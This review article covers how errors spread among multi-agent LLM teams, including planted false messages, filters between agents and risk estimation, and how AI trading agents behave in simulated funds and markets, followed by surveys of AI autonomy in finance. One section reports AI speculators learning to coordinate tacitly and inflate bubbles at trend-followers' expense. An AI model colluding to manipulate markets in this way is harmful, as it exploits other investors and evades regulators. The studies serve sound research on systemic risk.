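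*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) isolates the effect of a false message by keeping the second agent's evidence fixed and changing only the message it receives from the first. In the test with the largest effect, a single wrong message made the second agent abandon 32% of its correct answers, although it had enough evidence to get them right. In 94% of the cases that the researchers audited, the second agent switched to the first agent's particular wrong answer, which rules out mere confusion as the main cause.

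### A model of adoption

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a team as a network in which a link means that one agent reads another's output. An agent has adopted an error if its output states the error or relies on it. Mentioning the error only to reject it doesn't count. In each round, every neighbour that has adopted the error passes it on with probability β, and an agent that has adopted it drops it with probability δ. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i has adopted the error, then

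sᵢ(next round) = (1 − δ) sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β sⱼ)]

where the product covers the agents whose output i reads. The first term is the chance that i already had the error and kept it. The square bracket is the chance that at least one neighbour passes it on. One success is enough, so this is a contagion model, unlike Watts's rule in which an agent waits for a certain share of its neighbours.

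While few agents have the error, each round multiplies the expected number of adopters by about 1 − δ + βρ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the message network. To find it, write a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 everywhere else. The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of that table in absolute size. In practical terms, it is the factor by which the number of possible message routes grows with each extra step. If every agent reads k others, ρ is k. The error grows at first if

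βρ > δ

Take four agents who all read one another, so that ρ is 3. For fully connected agents, Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. Then βρ is 1.11, more than 40 times δ, and the number of adopters roughly doubles in the first round. If one agent starts with the error, the full formula gives these averages:

| Round | Expected adopters out of 4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.0 |
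| 3 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3.8 |

The growth slows because the team runs out of agents to convince. More self-correction would not stop the error from spreading. Even if every agent dropped the error after a single round (δ = 1), the number of adopters would still grow by about 11% a round at first. With δ at 0.025, stopping the spread would require β to be below about 0.008, so an agent could adopt the error in no more than about one in 120 exposures.

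### An error doesn't need a loop

Xie and colleagues tested a one-way chain of five agents, in which each agent reads only the one before it, and average adoption of the error reached 92%. But the criterion predicts that any error in such a chain will shrink, however readily agents adopt it, because every message route ends at the last agent and the spectral radius is therefore zero.

The criterion fails here because it describes growth over many rounds, which requires messages to return to agents that have already sent one. In a chain, the error spreads to the end if each agent adopts it from the one before. The fitted β for the chain was 0.92, so if each agent has one chance to adopt the error, the probability that it reaches the fifth agent is 0.92⁴, or about 72%. Repeated exposure in later rounds raises this probability.

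The branching ratio describes the chain better. Each adoption causes 0.92 more on average, so the error would die out in an endless chain, but only after reaching an average of 1/(1 − 0.92), or about 12, agents. A chain of five agents is too short for that to help. Similarly, a change of speed can pass down a line of cars on a straight road without any feedback loop. A team with a spectral radius of zero therefore has no loops but may still be unsafe. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

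The fitted values for teams of five were:

| Shape of the network | β | δ | Spectral radius | Final adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (one hub, four workers) | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with random return links | 0.85 | 0.020 | up to 1.7 | 82% |
| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

The fitted β is much lower in the fully connected team, where an agent reads four messages a round, than in the chain, where it reads one. An agent may give each message less weight when it reads several. If so, β isn't a fixed trait of an agent, and a value measured in one team can't be used to predict how an error will spread in a team with a different shape.

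The model follows the observed curves closely, but this was an easy test because Xie and colleagues ran each network for five rounds and fitted two parameters to the last four. The "error" was a random codeword, and they counted an agent as having adopted it if its output contained the exact string. This measures how readily agents copy text, which may differ from how readily they believe a false claim.

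### Six frameworks and one outdated notice

Xie and colleagues used a more realistic error to test six popular software frameworks for building agent teams. They gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and counted how many of the team's three or four agents then relied on it.

| Framework | Shape | Final adoption |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% |
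| LangGraph | Star | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% |
| AutoGen | Fully connected | 100% |
| CAMEL | Fully connected | 100% |

Some of these teams included an agent to review the others' work, but the error still spread. When all four agents in a team adopt the error, one has received it from outside and three from teammates, so the internal share is 75%, the highest possible for a team of that size.

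These results depend heavily on where the notice was placed. Xie and colleagues put it in the first agent's standing instructions, which an agent is supposed to follow. In a separate test, they inserted a false claim as an ordinary message. When the claim was worded plainly, it rarely reached the team's final result in most frameworks and tasks, and the highest rate was 47% of runs, for MetaGPT on maths problems. More persuasive wording raised the rate to 85% or more in most cases. The figures near 100% in the table therefore show what happens once an agent has accepted an error, and are weak evidence of how often an agent would accept one.

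Xie and colleagues also argue that an error gets harder to reverse as a project goes on. They count the rounds of contaminated work before the correction, which rose from 1.0 when the correction came at step 2 to 3.9 when it came at step 6. But this count would rise with delay even if a late correction worked just as well as an early one. It measures how much work the team may have to redo, not how strongly the agents resist correction.

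### Do teams correct their own mistakes?

Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the work of a four-agent chain that answered questions about company accounts. Without any checks, 60.7% of them reached the final report. Most of the rest disappeared when the third agent turned the calculations into prose, possibly because it left many figures out.

The errors that remained were harder to spot. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, flagged 72% of the planted errors in the first agent's output, but only 51% after the fourth agent had finished. By then, a wrong number that an auditor could have looked up had become part of a percentage or an explanation.

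Planted errors may not behave like the errors agents make on their own. Singh and Pawar shifted dollar amounts at random by 15–40%, whereas a model's own mistakes are usually claims it would rate as plausible. A teammate built on the same model may rate them as plausible too, which would make them harder to catch. But researchers can also give a planted error more authority than an accidental one would have, as Xie and colleagues did with the notice.

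Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, studied errors that arose unprompted. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as vaccines and the Roman Empire, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how far its claims departed from reference facts. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last. Of the claims they traced from one agent to the next, the later agent corrected 35%, weakened 19%, kept 21%, made 7% worse and deleted most of the rest.

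This is the best evidence here that teams can reduce ordinary mistakes, but the improvement is partly an effect of the design. Each model's average score exactly matches the average for one position in the chain, so GPT-5.3 apparently always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama third. Llama may simply have scored better than the others. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six orders. With GPT-5.3 last, the final score was about 0.33, compared with 0.42 for a single agent. Working in sequence therefore seems to explain some of the improvement, though less than the main result suggests.

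Their separate measure of factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.77, while the error score improved. Later agents had deleted some true details along with the false ones, so an answer could contain fewer errors without being more useful.

Better models may not make teams better at correcting errors. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that large models agree almost completely and rarely correct one another, whereas small models stay more independent. But a model that agrees by default may still be able to find an error. When Singh and Pawar asked models to look for the planted numbers in the first agent's output, the strongest model they tested, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87% of them, compared with 51% for Llama-3-70B. A team of strong models may therefore need an explicit instruction to question one another's output.

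### What a coordinator changes

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis and software repair. In "independent" teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. The other three kinds had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work, peers that debated, or both. Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator.

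It would be easy to read this as 17 times as many wrong answers, but that is impossible, because a single agent already failed 53% of the tasks. The figures are estimates, from records of the agents' work, of how much extra computation coordination failures caused. The change in the share of failed tasks was far smaller:

| Arrangement | Growth in the work records | Tasks failed | Compared with one agent |
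|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 53% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 63% | 1.18 |
| Debating peers | 7.8 | 52% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator | 4.4 | 54% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator and peers | 5.1 | 55% | 1.03 |

The last column comes from average success rates. Kim and colleagues themselves put the ratio of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) states that if agents make errors independently and any one error spoils the result, a team of n agents can fail at most n times as often as one agent. For example, a team of four agents that each err 5% of the time would fail 18.5% of the time, or 3.7 times as often as one agent. The limit does not apply when one agent's error causes other agents to err.

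Independent agents never read one another's work, so they can't spread errors to one another, but they also can't correct one another's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that teams whose members checked one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Extra communication could also do harm. Teams with both a coordinator and direct links between peers accumulated more numerical errors than single agents, apparently because they passed on rounding mistakes.

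Fewer factual errors did not lead to more completed tasks on average, probably because communication left agents less text for reasoning. Every arrangement had the same limit on total text, and messages counted toward it. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, a coordinator lowered the rate from 57% to 28%.

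The main comparison used models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues then used their results to predict how teams of newer models would do on one web-search benchmark, and their predictions were off by about 6 percentage points on average. This suggests that the effect of team structure on performance carries over to some newer models, but it does not directly test how errors spread among them.

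A coordinator also becomes a single point of failure. In the star-shaped teams that Xie and colleagues tested, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent. An error that began with a worker had an adoption rate of only 16% in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. Coordinators seem to have been much less likely to accept errors from workers than workers were to accept errors from them. A model with the same β for every link can't represent this difference, and the spectral radius doesn't depend on where an error starts.

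### Stopping errors between agents

Xie and colleagues built a filter that sits between the agents. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If the confirmed claims support a new claim, the filter passes it on. If they contradict it, the filter returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. When the filter can't decide, it either adds a warning label or checks the claim further, depending on the setting.

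Without the filter, the planted error stayed out of the final result in about 2% of runs. The filter raised this to 89% on its fastest setting and 94% on its strictest. The 89% is an average over frameworks and types of planted message, and the lowest rate for any combination was 58%, in LangGraph.

The filter has to block messages to be useful. When Xie and colleagues set it to detect false claims but not block them, the error stayed out of only 3% of final results. Asking each agent to review its own work before sending it kept the error out of 32%, still far less than the filter did when it could block messages.

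The fitted values show that the filter works by lowering β. In LangGraph, the fastest setting reduced β from 0.42 to 0.07, and average adoption at the end of a run fell from 80% to 18%. The strictest setting reduced β to 0.04 and adoption to 4%. Even then βρ was greater than δ, so the criterion still predicted growth, but only by about 7% a round, and the runs ended before the error could spread far. The remaining growth could matter more in a team that works for hundreds of rounds.

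Protection took a lot of computation. Each successful run without the error used about 21,000 tokens (the small units of text a model processes) on the fastest setting and 58,000 on the strictest. The filter also relied on a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues had built, so it would probably do worse on questions whose answers nobody has collected in advance.

Singh and Pawar tested a simpler filter, a program that compares numbers with known correct values. Running it after every agent reduced the share of errors that survived to 16.2%, while a single check at the end left 58.4%, hardly better than no check. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the tool. The comparison exaggerates the effect of timing, though, because the final check could only detect errors, while the earlier ones also sent corrections to the next agent. The first check alone caught 75% of the errors,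 and adding the other two raised this only to 77%, which is stronger evidence for checking early.

In about a third of the cases that the program caught, the next agent removed the wrong number but did not put in the right one. The average quality score of the reports fell from 4.4 to 3.9 out of 5, mostly because of these missing numbers.

### Estimating inherited risk

Checking every message takes a lot of work, so it would help to know which answers are likely to have inherited an error. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from the record of a completed run. Earlier methods assumed that a doubtful message can only make the receiver's answer riskier. Its method also allows for a receiver that corrects a mistake in a message, or one that goes wrong after receiving a correct message.

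Their model works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error:

log-odds of error = own score + Σ [(1 − r) × effect if sender is right + r × effect if sender is wrong]

The receiver's own score comes from signals such as its stated confidence, and r is the estimated chance that the sender is wrong. The sum covers all senders. A trained program estimates the two effects from the message and the receiver's reply.

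Suppose the receiver's own score is −1, a 27% risk of error, and there is a 60% chance that the sender is wrong. If the receiver seems to have accepted the message, the effects might be −1 for a right sender and +2 for a wrong one. Weighting these effects by their probabilities and adding them to the receiver's own score gives −0.2, so the risk rises to 45%. If the receiver seems to have spotted a problem and corrected it, the effect for a wrong sender might be −1, which brings the total to −2 and lowers the risk to 12%. The method repeats this calculation from the first agent to the last, so a risk early in the run can affect the estimate for the final answer.

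Ganguly and colleagues measured how often the method ranked a wrong final answer as riskier than a right one, where guessing would score 50%. Using the messages between agents raised the score by about 5 percentage points on average compared with using the final agent's text alone. In chains, carrying the risk through several agents raised the score from 63.1% to 65.5%. Both gains are modest, and on medical questions with the smallest model, the method was often hardly better than guessing.

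The tests covered only teams of four agents using small Qwen3 models (up to 4 billion parameters). The method learns which exchanges tend to accompany errors, not which cause them. It needs the receiver's reply, so it can't stop an agent from adopting an error. But it can help operators choose which finished answers to check or run again.

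## Experiments: do AI investors run, herd or steady a market?

Agents in a team pass errors to one another in messages. Investors can also affect one another without communicating, through prices or the cash a fund has left. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups put AI agents into simulated funds and markets. Some agents pulled out of a sound fund, some kept prices close to what the asset was worth, and some inflated bubbles.

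### A fund that is sound if enough investors stay

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors who hold one share each. Thirty of them choose whether to redeem their share, which means handing it back for 1 unit of cash now, or to stay. The other 20 always stay. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, as in a fire sale, and the investors who stay bear the loss. Each of them receives

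2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where W is the number who redeem and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how good the fund's investments are.

At θ = 0.7, an investor who stays gets 1.40 if nobody redeems, 1.31 if ten others do, and 0.92 if all 29 others do. Staying is therefore better if most of the others stay, but not if they all redeem. The same is true for any θ between 0.5 and about 0.76. Whatever the others do, redeeming is better below that range and staying is better above it.

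Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. A Q-learning agent learns by trial and error. It keeps a table with a value for each action in each situation, and after every round it updates the value of the action it took:

new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × payoff

A Q-learning agent usually takes the action with the higher value but sometimes picks one at random to explore, less often as training goes on. It never receives the payoff formula. The Q-learning agents went through 25 separate training runs of 500,000 rounds each. The LLM investors were 30 separate copies of one model, DeepSeek's R1-0528. Their instructions included the formula, and each copy made only one decision per run, over three runs.

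| Version of the game | Q-learning agents | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Certain return | All redeem below θ = 0.56, all stay above it | Split between about 0.5 and 0.76, unanimous outside that range |
| Fund may default | All redeem up to about 0.85 | Almost unchanged |
| Certain return, noisy private signals about θ | Some redeem and some stay, with more redeeming than theory predicts | All reason with a cutoff, close to theory |

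In the second version, the fund earns its full return with probability θ and otherwise pays nothing to those who stayed. The average payoff is unchanged, so default risk should not affect an investor who cares only about averages. The LLMs calculated the average and ignored the risk, but the Q-learning agents abandoned sound funds.

### The hot stove effect

The "hot stove effect" occurs when learners avoid an action after a bad experience and so never find out that it usually turns out well. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either.

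For example, when θ = 0.8 and everyone stays, staying pays 2 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, or 1.6 on average, while redeeming always pays 1. Each default cuts the learned value of staying by a tenth, so five in a row reduce it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the value of redeeming. The chance of this in any five rounds is only about 1 in 3,000, but the agents meet each situation thousands of times. An agent that then prefers to redeem learns about staying only when it explores, which it does less and less often.

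The other investors make recovery harder. If they all stayed, one successful try would raise the value from 0.94 to 1.05, and the agent would go back to staying. But a default simultaneously hits everyone who stayed, so the others have probably turned pessimistic too. If all 29 redeem, a successful try pays only 1.31 and raises the value to 0.98, which isn't enough.

The agents therefore flee the fund partly because they all share a bias, which is a common-mode failure, and partly because of feedback between investors. Anand and colleagues tested a lone investor only in the version without default risk. Repeating that test with default risk would show how much of the flight comes from the bias alone.

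Other tests support the explanation. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the point at which the agents stopped redeeming fell by about 0.2, to a level where redeeming was no longer clearly a mistake. At θ = 0.8, the agents first learned to stay and then drifted back to redeeming. Agents that gave more weight to recent payoffs drifted back sooner, while the slowest learners were still staying when training ended.

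The effect depends on how the agents learn. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that continued exploration would correct the bias, but they consider it unrealistic because exploring costs money. That is reasonable for an agent that learns with real funds, but an agent trained in a simulator can explore cheaply, and few agents could experience hundreds of thousands of fund crises outside a simulator.

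### The same sums, different guesses about the others

The LLMs' problem was that they disagreed about what the others would do. At θ = 0.55, staying pays only if no more than 13 others redeem. The exact break-even point is 13.3, and the figure in the LLMs' written reasoning averaged 13.6. Some LLMs assumed that everyone would choose the best outcome for the group, so they stayed. Others expected caution, treated each choice as equally likely or prepared for the worst, so they redeemed.

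All 30 agents had the same instructions, and Anand and colleagues had set the model's randomness to its minimum. Tiny numerical differences between runs of the model still led identical agents to different conclusions. Such variety makes it less likely that all the agents withdraw, but it also makes the number of withdrawals hard to predict.

Private signals gave the LLMs a common way to reason. Each investor now saw θ with its own random error of up to 0.05 in either direction. All 30 LLMs inferred that the other investors had similar signals and would probably redeem if theirs fell below some cutoff, which they could then work out. In theory, the cutoff is about 0.57.

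A Q-learning agent can't make that inference, because it only links each signal to past payoffs. When signals differ, some agents redeem. This lowers the payoff for those who stay, so they learn to value staying less. In the working paper, noisy signals made the Q-learning agents redeem too often, but also prevented unanimous redemption when there was no default risk. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a summary for a wider audience, describes these agents more simply as "unresponsive" to private signals.

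The LLMs followed the same rule but did not always take the same action, although the summary also says that signals lead them to act alike. At θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their signals fell on different sides of the cutoff. The rule also allows panic, since investors with signals between 0.5 and 0.57 redeem from a fund that would have paid them more if everyone had stayed.

### Following the crowd

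In the fund game, all the investors decide at once. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, studies traders who can see what earlier traders did. It repeats a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals received private signals about whether an asset was worth a lot or a little, but replaces the professionals with four LLMs: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

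Following the crowd can be sensible. Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time and the price is fixed. Two traders have bought because their signals were good, and a third has a bad signal. The bad signal cancels one of the good ones, leaving a 70% chance that the asset is worth a lot, so the third trader should buy too. But later traders learn nothing from that purchase, so if the first two signals were wrong, everyone may keep buying an overpriced asset. Economists call this an information cascade.

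The LLMs traded on their own signals in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the game, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades made up 0–9% of the LLMs' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the LLMs ignored their own signals, they traded against the crowd.

Hansen and Lee call trading on one's own signal "rational", but it isn't always the most profitable choice, and the LLMs sometimes earned less because they gave too little weight to what others had done. With extra guidance on maximising profit, which the professionals had not received, the LLMs did join cascades when that was profitable, though still not readily. A firm that uses LLMs to trade would probably give them similar guidance.

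The original experiment used neutral colours for its signals. Hansen and Lee found that using green for good news and red for bad changed little, but when they swapped the colours, the LLMs made very few rational trades. The LLMs' apparent independence from the crowd therefore depends partly on the signals not contradicting familiar associations.

The experiment measures whether agents copy one another. Hansen and Lee deliberately set aside other causes of correlated behaviour, such as shared models, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

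### A floor under diversification

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured how alike different models are. Seven LLMs each responded five times to each of 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied recent price movements, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. For each model, Ross and colleagues estimated how its trades responded to this gap and removed that response. They then compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

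Independent leftovers tend to cancel out, but correlated ones do so only in part. For N agents, the variance of the average leftover is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for one agent and ρ is the average correlation between two agents. The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows. The second doesn't depend on N, so it sets a floor. Ross and colleagues found a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which gives these values:

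| Number of agents | Variance if independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

Even an unlimited number of such agents would therefore even out their leftovers no better than about two independent ones.

More capable models behaved more alike. Capability, measured by general-purpose tests, and a shared provider together explained about half of the variation in how alike pairs of models behaved. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, so buying models from several providers may give less protection than it seems to.

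This pattern could have other causes. The leftovers include sensible reactions to volatility and analysts' opinions, so two competent models may agree because both respond correctly to the scenario. A weaker model may also answer more erratically, which lowers its correlation with every other model. The 21 pairs also come from only seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would.

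Ross and colleagues then simulated a market whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They mixed traders who bought and sold at random with copies of one LLM (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Gemini model). In five runs per condition, the price stayed closer to the true value as the share of LLM traders rose. The agents' agreement helped because they estimated that value fairly accurately and traded towards it.

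In another test, with three runs per condition, every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were LLMs, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. 42–68% of the LLMs' orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were mixed and generic.

Most of this looks like a common-mode failure. The false comments reached every agent directly, so each would probably have misjudged the asset even if it had traded alone. The result supports the claim that shared misinformation can turn a stabilising group into a destabilising one. It is weaker evidence that better models are riskier. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, had the lowest share of helpful orders and the least capable had the highest, but each market contained copies of a single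 model, so the measured correlation between different models could not have affected the results.

### Bubbles without any news

In the markets that Ross and colleagues simulated, the agents were told roughly what the asset was worth. In another series of experiments, agents had to work this out, and the price depended on what they all expected. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 LLMs in a market that the economist Cars Hommes and others had designed for human volunteers. Six agents forecast the next period's price for 50 periods, and the current price is

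(average forecast + 3) / 1.05

where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. The asset is worth 3/0.05, or 60. The agents know the dividend and the interest rate, but not the formula for the price.

Suppose the price rises from 60 to 61. If every agent expects the latest price to last, the next price is 60.95, and the price then drifts back to 60. Agents have to forecast two periods beyond the last price they have seen, so if they all expect the rise of 1 to repeat in both periods, they forecast 63. The next price is then 62.9, and repeating the calculation gives 66.3, 72.4, 83.6 and 103.8. The whole bubble is internal, because nothing outside the market changes.

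Earlier experiments had suggested that LLMs would steady such markets. According to Saxena and colleagues, Henning and colleagues found fewer bubbles among older LLMs than among people, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found little variety in the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With a wider range of models, the results varied much more. Some weaker models formed no bubbles, but they also didn't forecast as economic theory predicts. Some of the most advanced models settled on 60. Others produced bubbles like those of human volunteers, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

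Mixing models made the outcome less predictable. With the same combination of models, the price could settle near 60 in one run and form repeated bubbles in another, sometimes when only a minority of the agents would have formed bubbles in a market of identical copies. Advanced models that had forecast 60 when trading with identical copies began to follow trends when they traded with trend-followers. Gemini-3-Flash increased its profits by doing this and made the market more volatile.

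The market's rules help explain the switch. Agents earn money for accurate forecasts, and a forecast that is wrong by more than 7 earns nothing. If the asset is worth 60 but its price is 100, an agent that keeps forecasting 60 earns nothing. An agent that could profit by selling an overpriced asset might behave differently. In Henning's experiment the agents invested cash, so the two sets of results may differ partly because of the rules and not only because of the models.

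Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found human-like behaviour in a market where LLM agents placed actual orders. The agents tended to sell assets that had gained value and keep those that had lost it (the disposition effect), and they expected recent price movements to continue. Together they reproduced patterns from a well-known 1988 experiment with human participants, such as more trading when traders disagreed more.

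This is consistent with Hansen and Lee's finding that LLMs rarely follow the crowd, which would mean giving up their own information because of what others do. An agent that keeps using its own information can still follow trends, because trend-following means expecting past price changes to continue.

### Speculators who feed a bubble

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied agents that profit from other people's trend-following. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulated market with three groups: positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall; arbitrageurs, who correct wrong prices but have limited means; and a few well-informed AI speculators.

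The speculators learn by trial and error and can also plan by estimating how an action now will affect later opportunities. After good news about the asset, they buy heavily at the same time and push the price above what the news justifies. The trend-followers buy in response, the speculators sell to them, and the price falls back. The news comes from outside the market, but the traders cause the additional rise and fall.

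Speculators have two reasons not to cooperate in such a scheme. Once the price is far too high, each gains by selling before the others. And if one spoils the plan before a large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing it. When trend-following was strong, the AI speculators overcame both problems without communicating, by learning to base their trades on whether the price crossed certain levels. Simpler Q-learning agents that only react to past outcomes don't produce this pattern, according to *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026).

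The idea that informed traders may inflate a bubble dates back to at least 1990, when the economist Bradford De Long and colleagues showed that rational speculators can amplify the effect of trend-followers. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives this result for learning agents that trade with a program that sets prices by a formula. Dou and Goldstein's new finding is that several agents learn to do this together without any agreement that a regulator could detect.

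Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because algorithms don't detect whether they are in a laboratory. But a learning agent's strategy still depends on the market it trained in. The simulated trend-followers were also designed to keep buying, whereas real investors who lost money to such schemes might learn to stop.

In their earlier work on collusion, Dou, Goldstein and Ji also found a bias much like the hot stove effect. In noisy markets, agents gave up aggressive trading after a few bad experiences. They then competed less, which raised their profits, whereas a similar bias in the fund game left every investor worse off. Similar flaws in learning can therefore cause different kinds of harm, depending on the market's rules.

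### Where the differences come from

Comparing one study with another can't show which difference mattered, because too many things changed at once. Comparisons within a study are more useful:

| Study | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | Replaced Q-learning agents with LLMs | Flight from sound funds stopped, but the LLMs disagreed when θ was middling |
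| Goldstein | Added planning to Q-learning | Agents inflated bubbles together |
| Anand and colleagues | Removed all mention of funds and investors from the LLMs' instructions | Fewer LLMs chose to redeem |
| Hansen and Lee | Added guidance on maximising profit | LLMs followed the crowd when it paid |
| Ross and colleagues | Replaced mixed comments with false ones | LLMs moved prices away from the true value |
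| Saxena and colleagues | Mixed different LLMs | Identical set-ups gave calm or bubbles |
| Anand and colleagues | Let the fund run out of cash, paying on a first-come basis | Q-learning agents redeemed up to θ = 0.95 instead of 0.85 |

The first row doesn't quite isolate the effect of architecture, because the LLMs were given the payoff formula and had no experience of a default, whereas the Q-learning agents had only their own payoffs to learn from. An LLM that could remember a series of losses might also become too cautious. Anand and colleagues suggest combining learning and reasoning in one agent as a next step. Comparing Q-learning with and without planning comes closer to isolating the effect of architecture.

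Differences in what the agents can know about the asset, and in what they earn by acting on that knowledge, explain much of the remaining disagreement. Agents with a good independent estimate of the asset's worth, who profit by trading on it, buy when the price is too low and sell when it is too high. This negative feedback explains the calm results of Ross and colleagues' first market. Agents push prices away from the asset's worth when their shared estimate is wrong, or when they can earn more by predicting or exploiting what others will do. Real markets don't display an asset's true value, so the calmest results come from unusually favourable conditions.

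The age of the models also limits the findings. Hansen and Lee's four LLMs date from 2024 and early 2025, and Anand and colleagues used a single LLM from May 2025. The two 2026 studies by Saxena and Ross include newer models, such as Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none of the experiments covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The results so far give little reason to expect steady improvement with each generation. Some newer models priced the asset correctly among copies of themselves but joined a bubble when other agents started one.

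## Surveys and expert assessments: how exposed are deployed systems?

The AI investors in these experiments traded in simulated markets. How much the results matter in practice depends partly on how many real firms let such agents trade or move money. Surveys provide a rough estimate for finance, the sector regulators have surveyed most.

### Many agents, little autonomy

The largest recent survey is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Centre surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. It defined agentic AI as systems that pursue a goal through a series of autonomous steps. Of the financial firms, 52% were at least piloting agentic AI, including 23% that had gone beyond a pilot.

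The published results don't show how many firms let AI agents trade or make payments. About 40% of firms were at least piloting AI for "trading and portfolio intelligence", but that category doesn't separate agents from other AI, or programs that place orders from programs that advise a person. The survey's payments category covers monitoring, which 62% of financial technology start-ups and 41% of traditional firms were using or piloting, but programs that monitor payments don't necessarily make them.

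The sample also poorly represents the firms that could start a cascade. The Centre recruited volunteers through partner organisations and LinkedIn, so firms keen on AI were probably more likely to respond. About 37% of the firms had fewer than 50 employees, and only 5% had more than 50,000.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked more directly about autonomy in their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that autonomous trading remained limited although most firms used AI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays the details from the Financial Times in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

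| Measure | Share of firms | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| At least piloting agentic AI | 52% | Cambridge Centre |
| Beyond the pilot stage | 23% | Cambridge Centre |
| Have deployed AI agents | 80% | Bank and FCA |
| Give agents a high degree of autonomy | 2% | Bank and FCA |
| Expect agents to execute trades within a year | under 10% | Bank and FCA |

The gap between 80% and 2% suggests that most of these "agents" do little without a person's approval, so the 2% is the better guide to exposure. But only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, so 2% is about two firms, and one more would have raised the figure by half. The percentage also gives a small broker the same weight as a global bank. 凤凰网 adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide on trades by itself, which is probably more informative than the percentage because these firms trade so much.

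### What counts as autonomous trading

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a body trading firms run to set their own standards, reached a similar conclusion in *AI in Trading* (2026). The paper's evidence comes from discussions with FMSB members, and it does not include the number who took part or the number who use each technique.

According to the FMSB, AI most often supplies an input to a larger trading system, such as a forecast of prices or trading volume. In some systems it also chooses the exchange for an order or splits a large order into smaller ones. Separate controls then check the size and price of each order before it reaches the market. The FMSB concludes that no AI in these markets trades fully autonomously, because people supervise the systems and can intervene.

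That claim is narrower than it may sound, because a supervisor who can stop a program doesn't approve each of its orders. The FMSB also notes that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. By the definition used here, autonomous trading has therefore been common for years, though autonomous trading by advanced AI remains rare.

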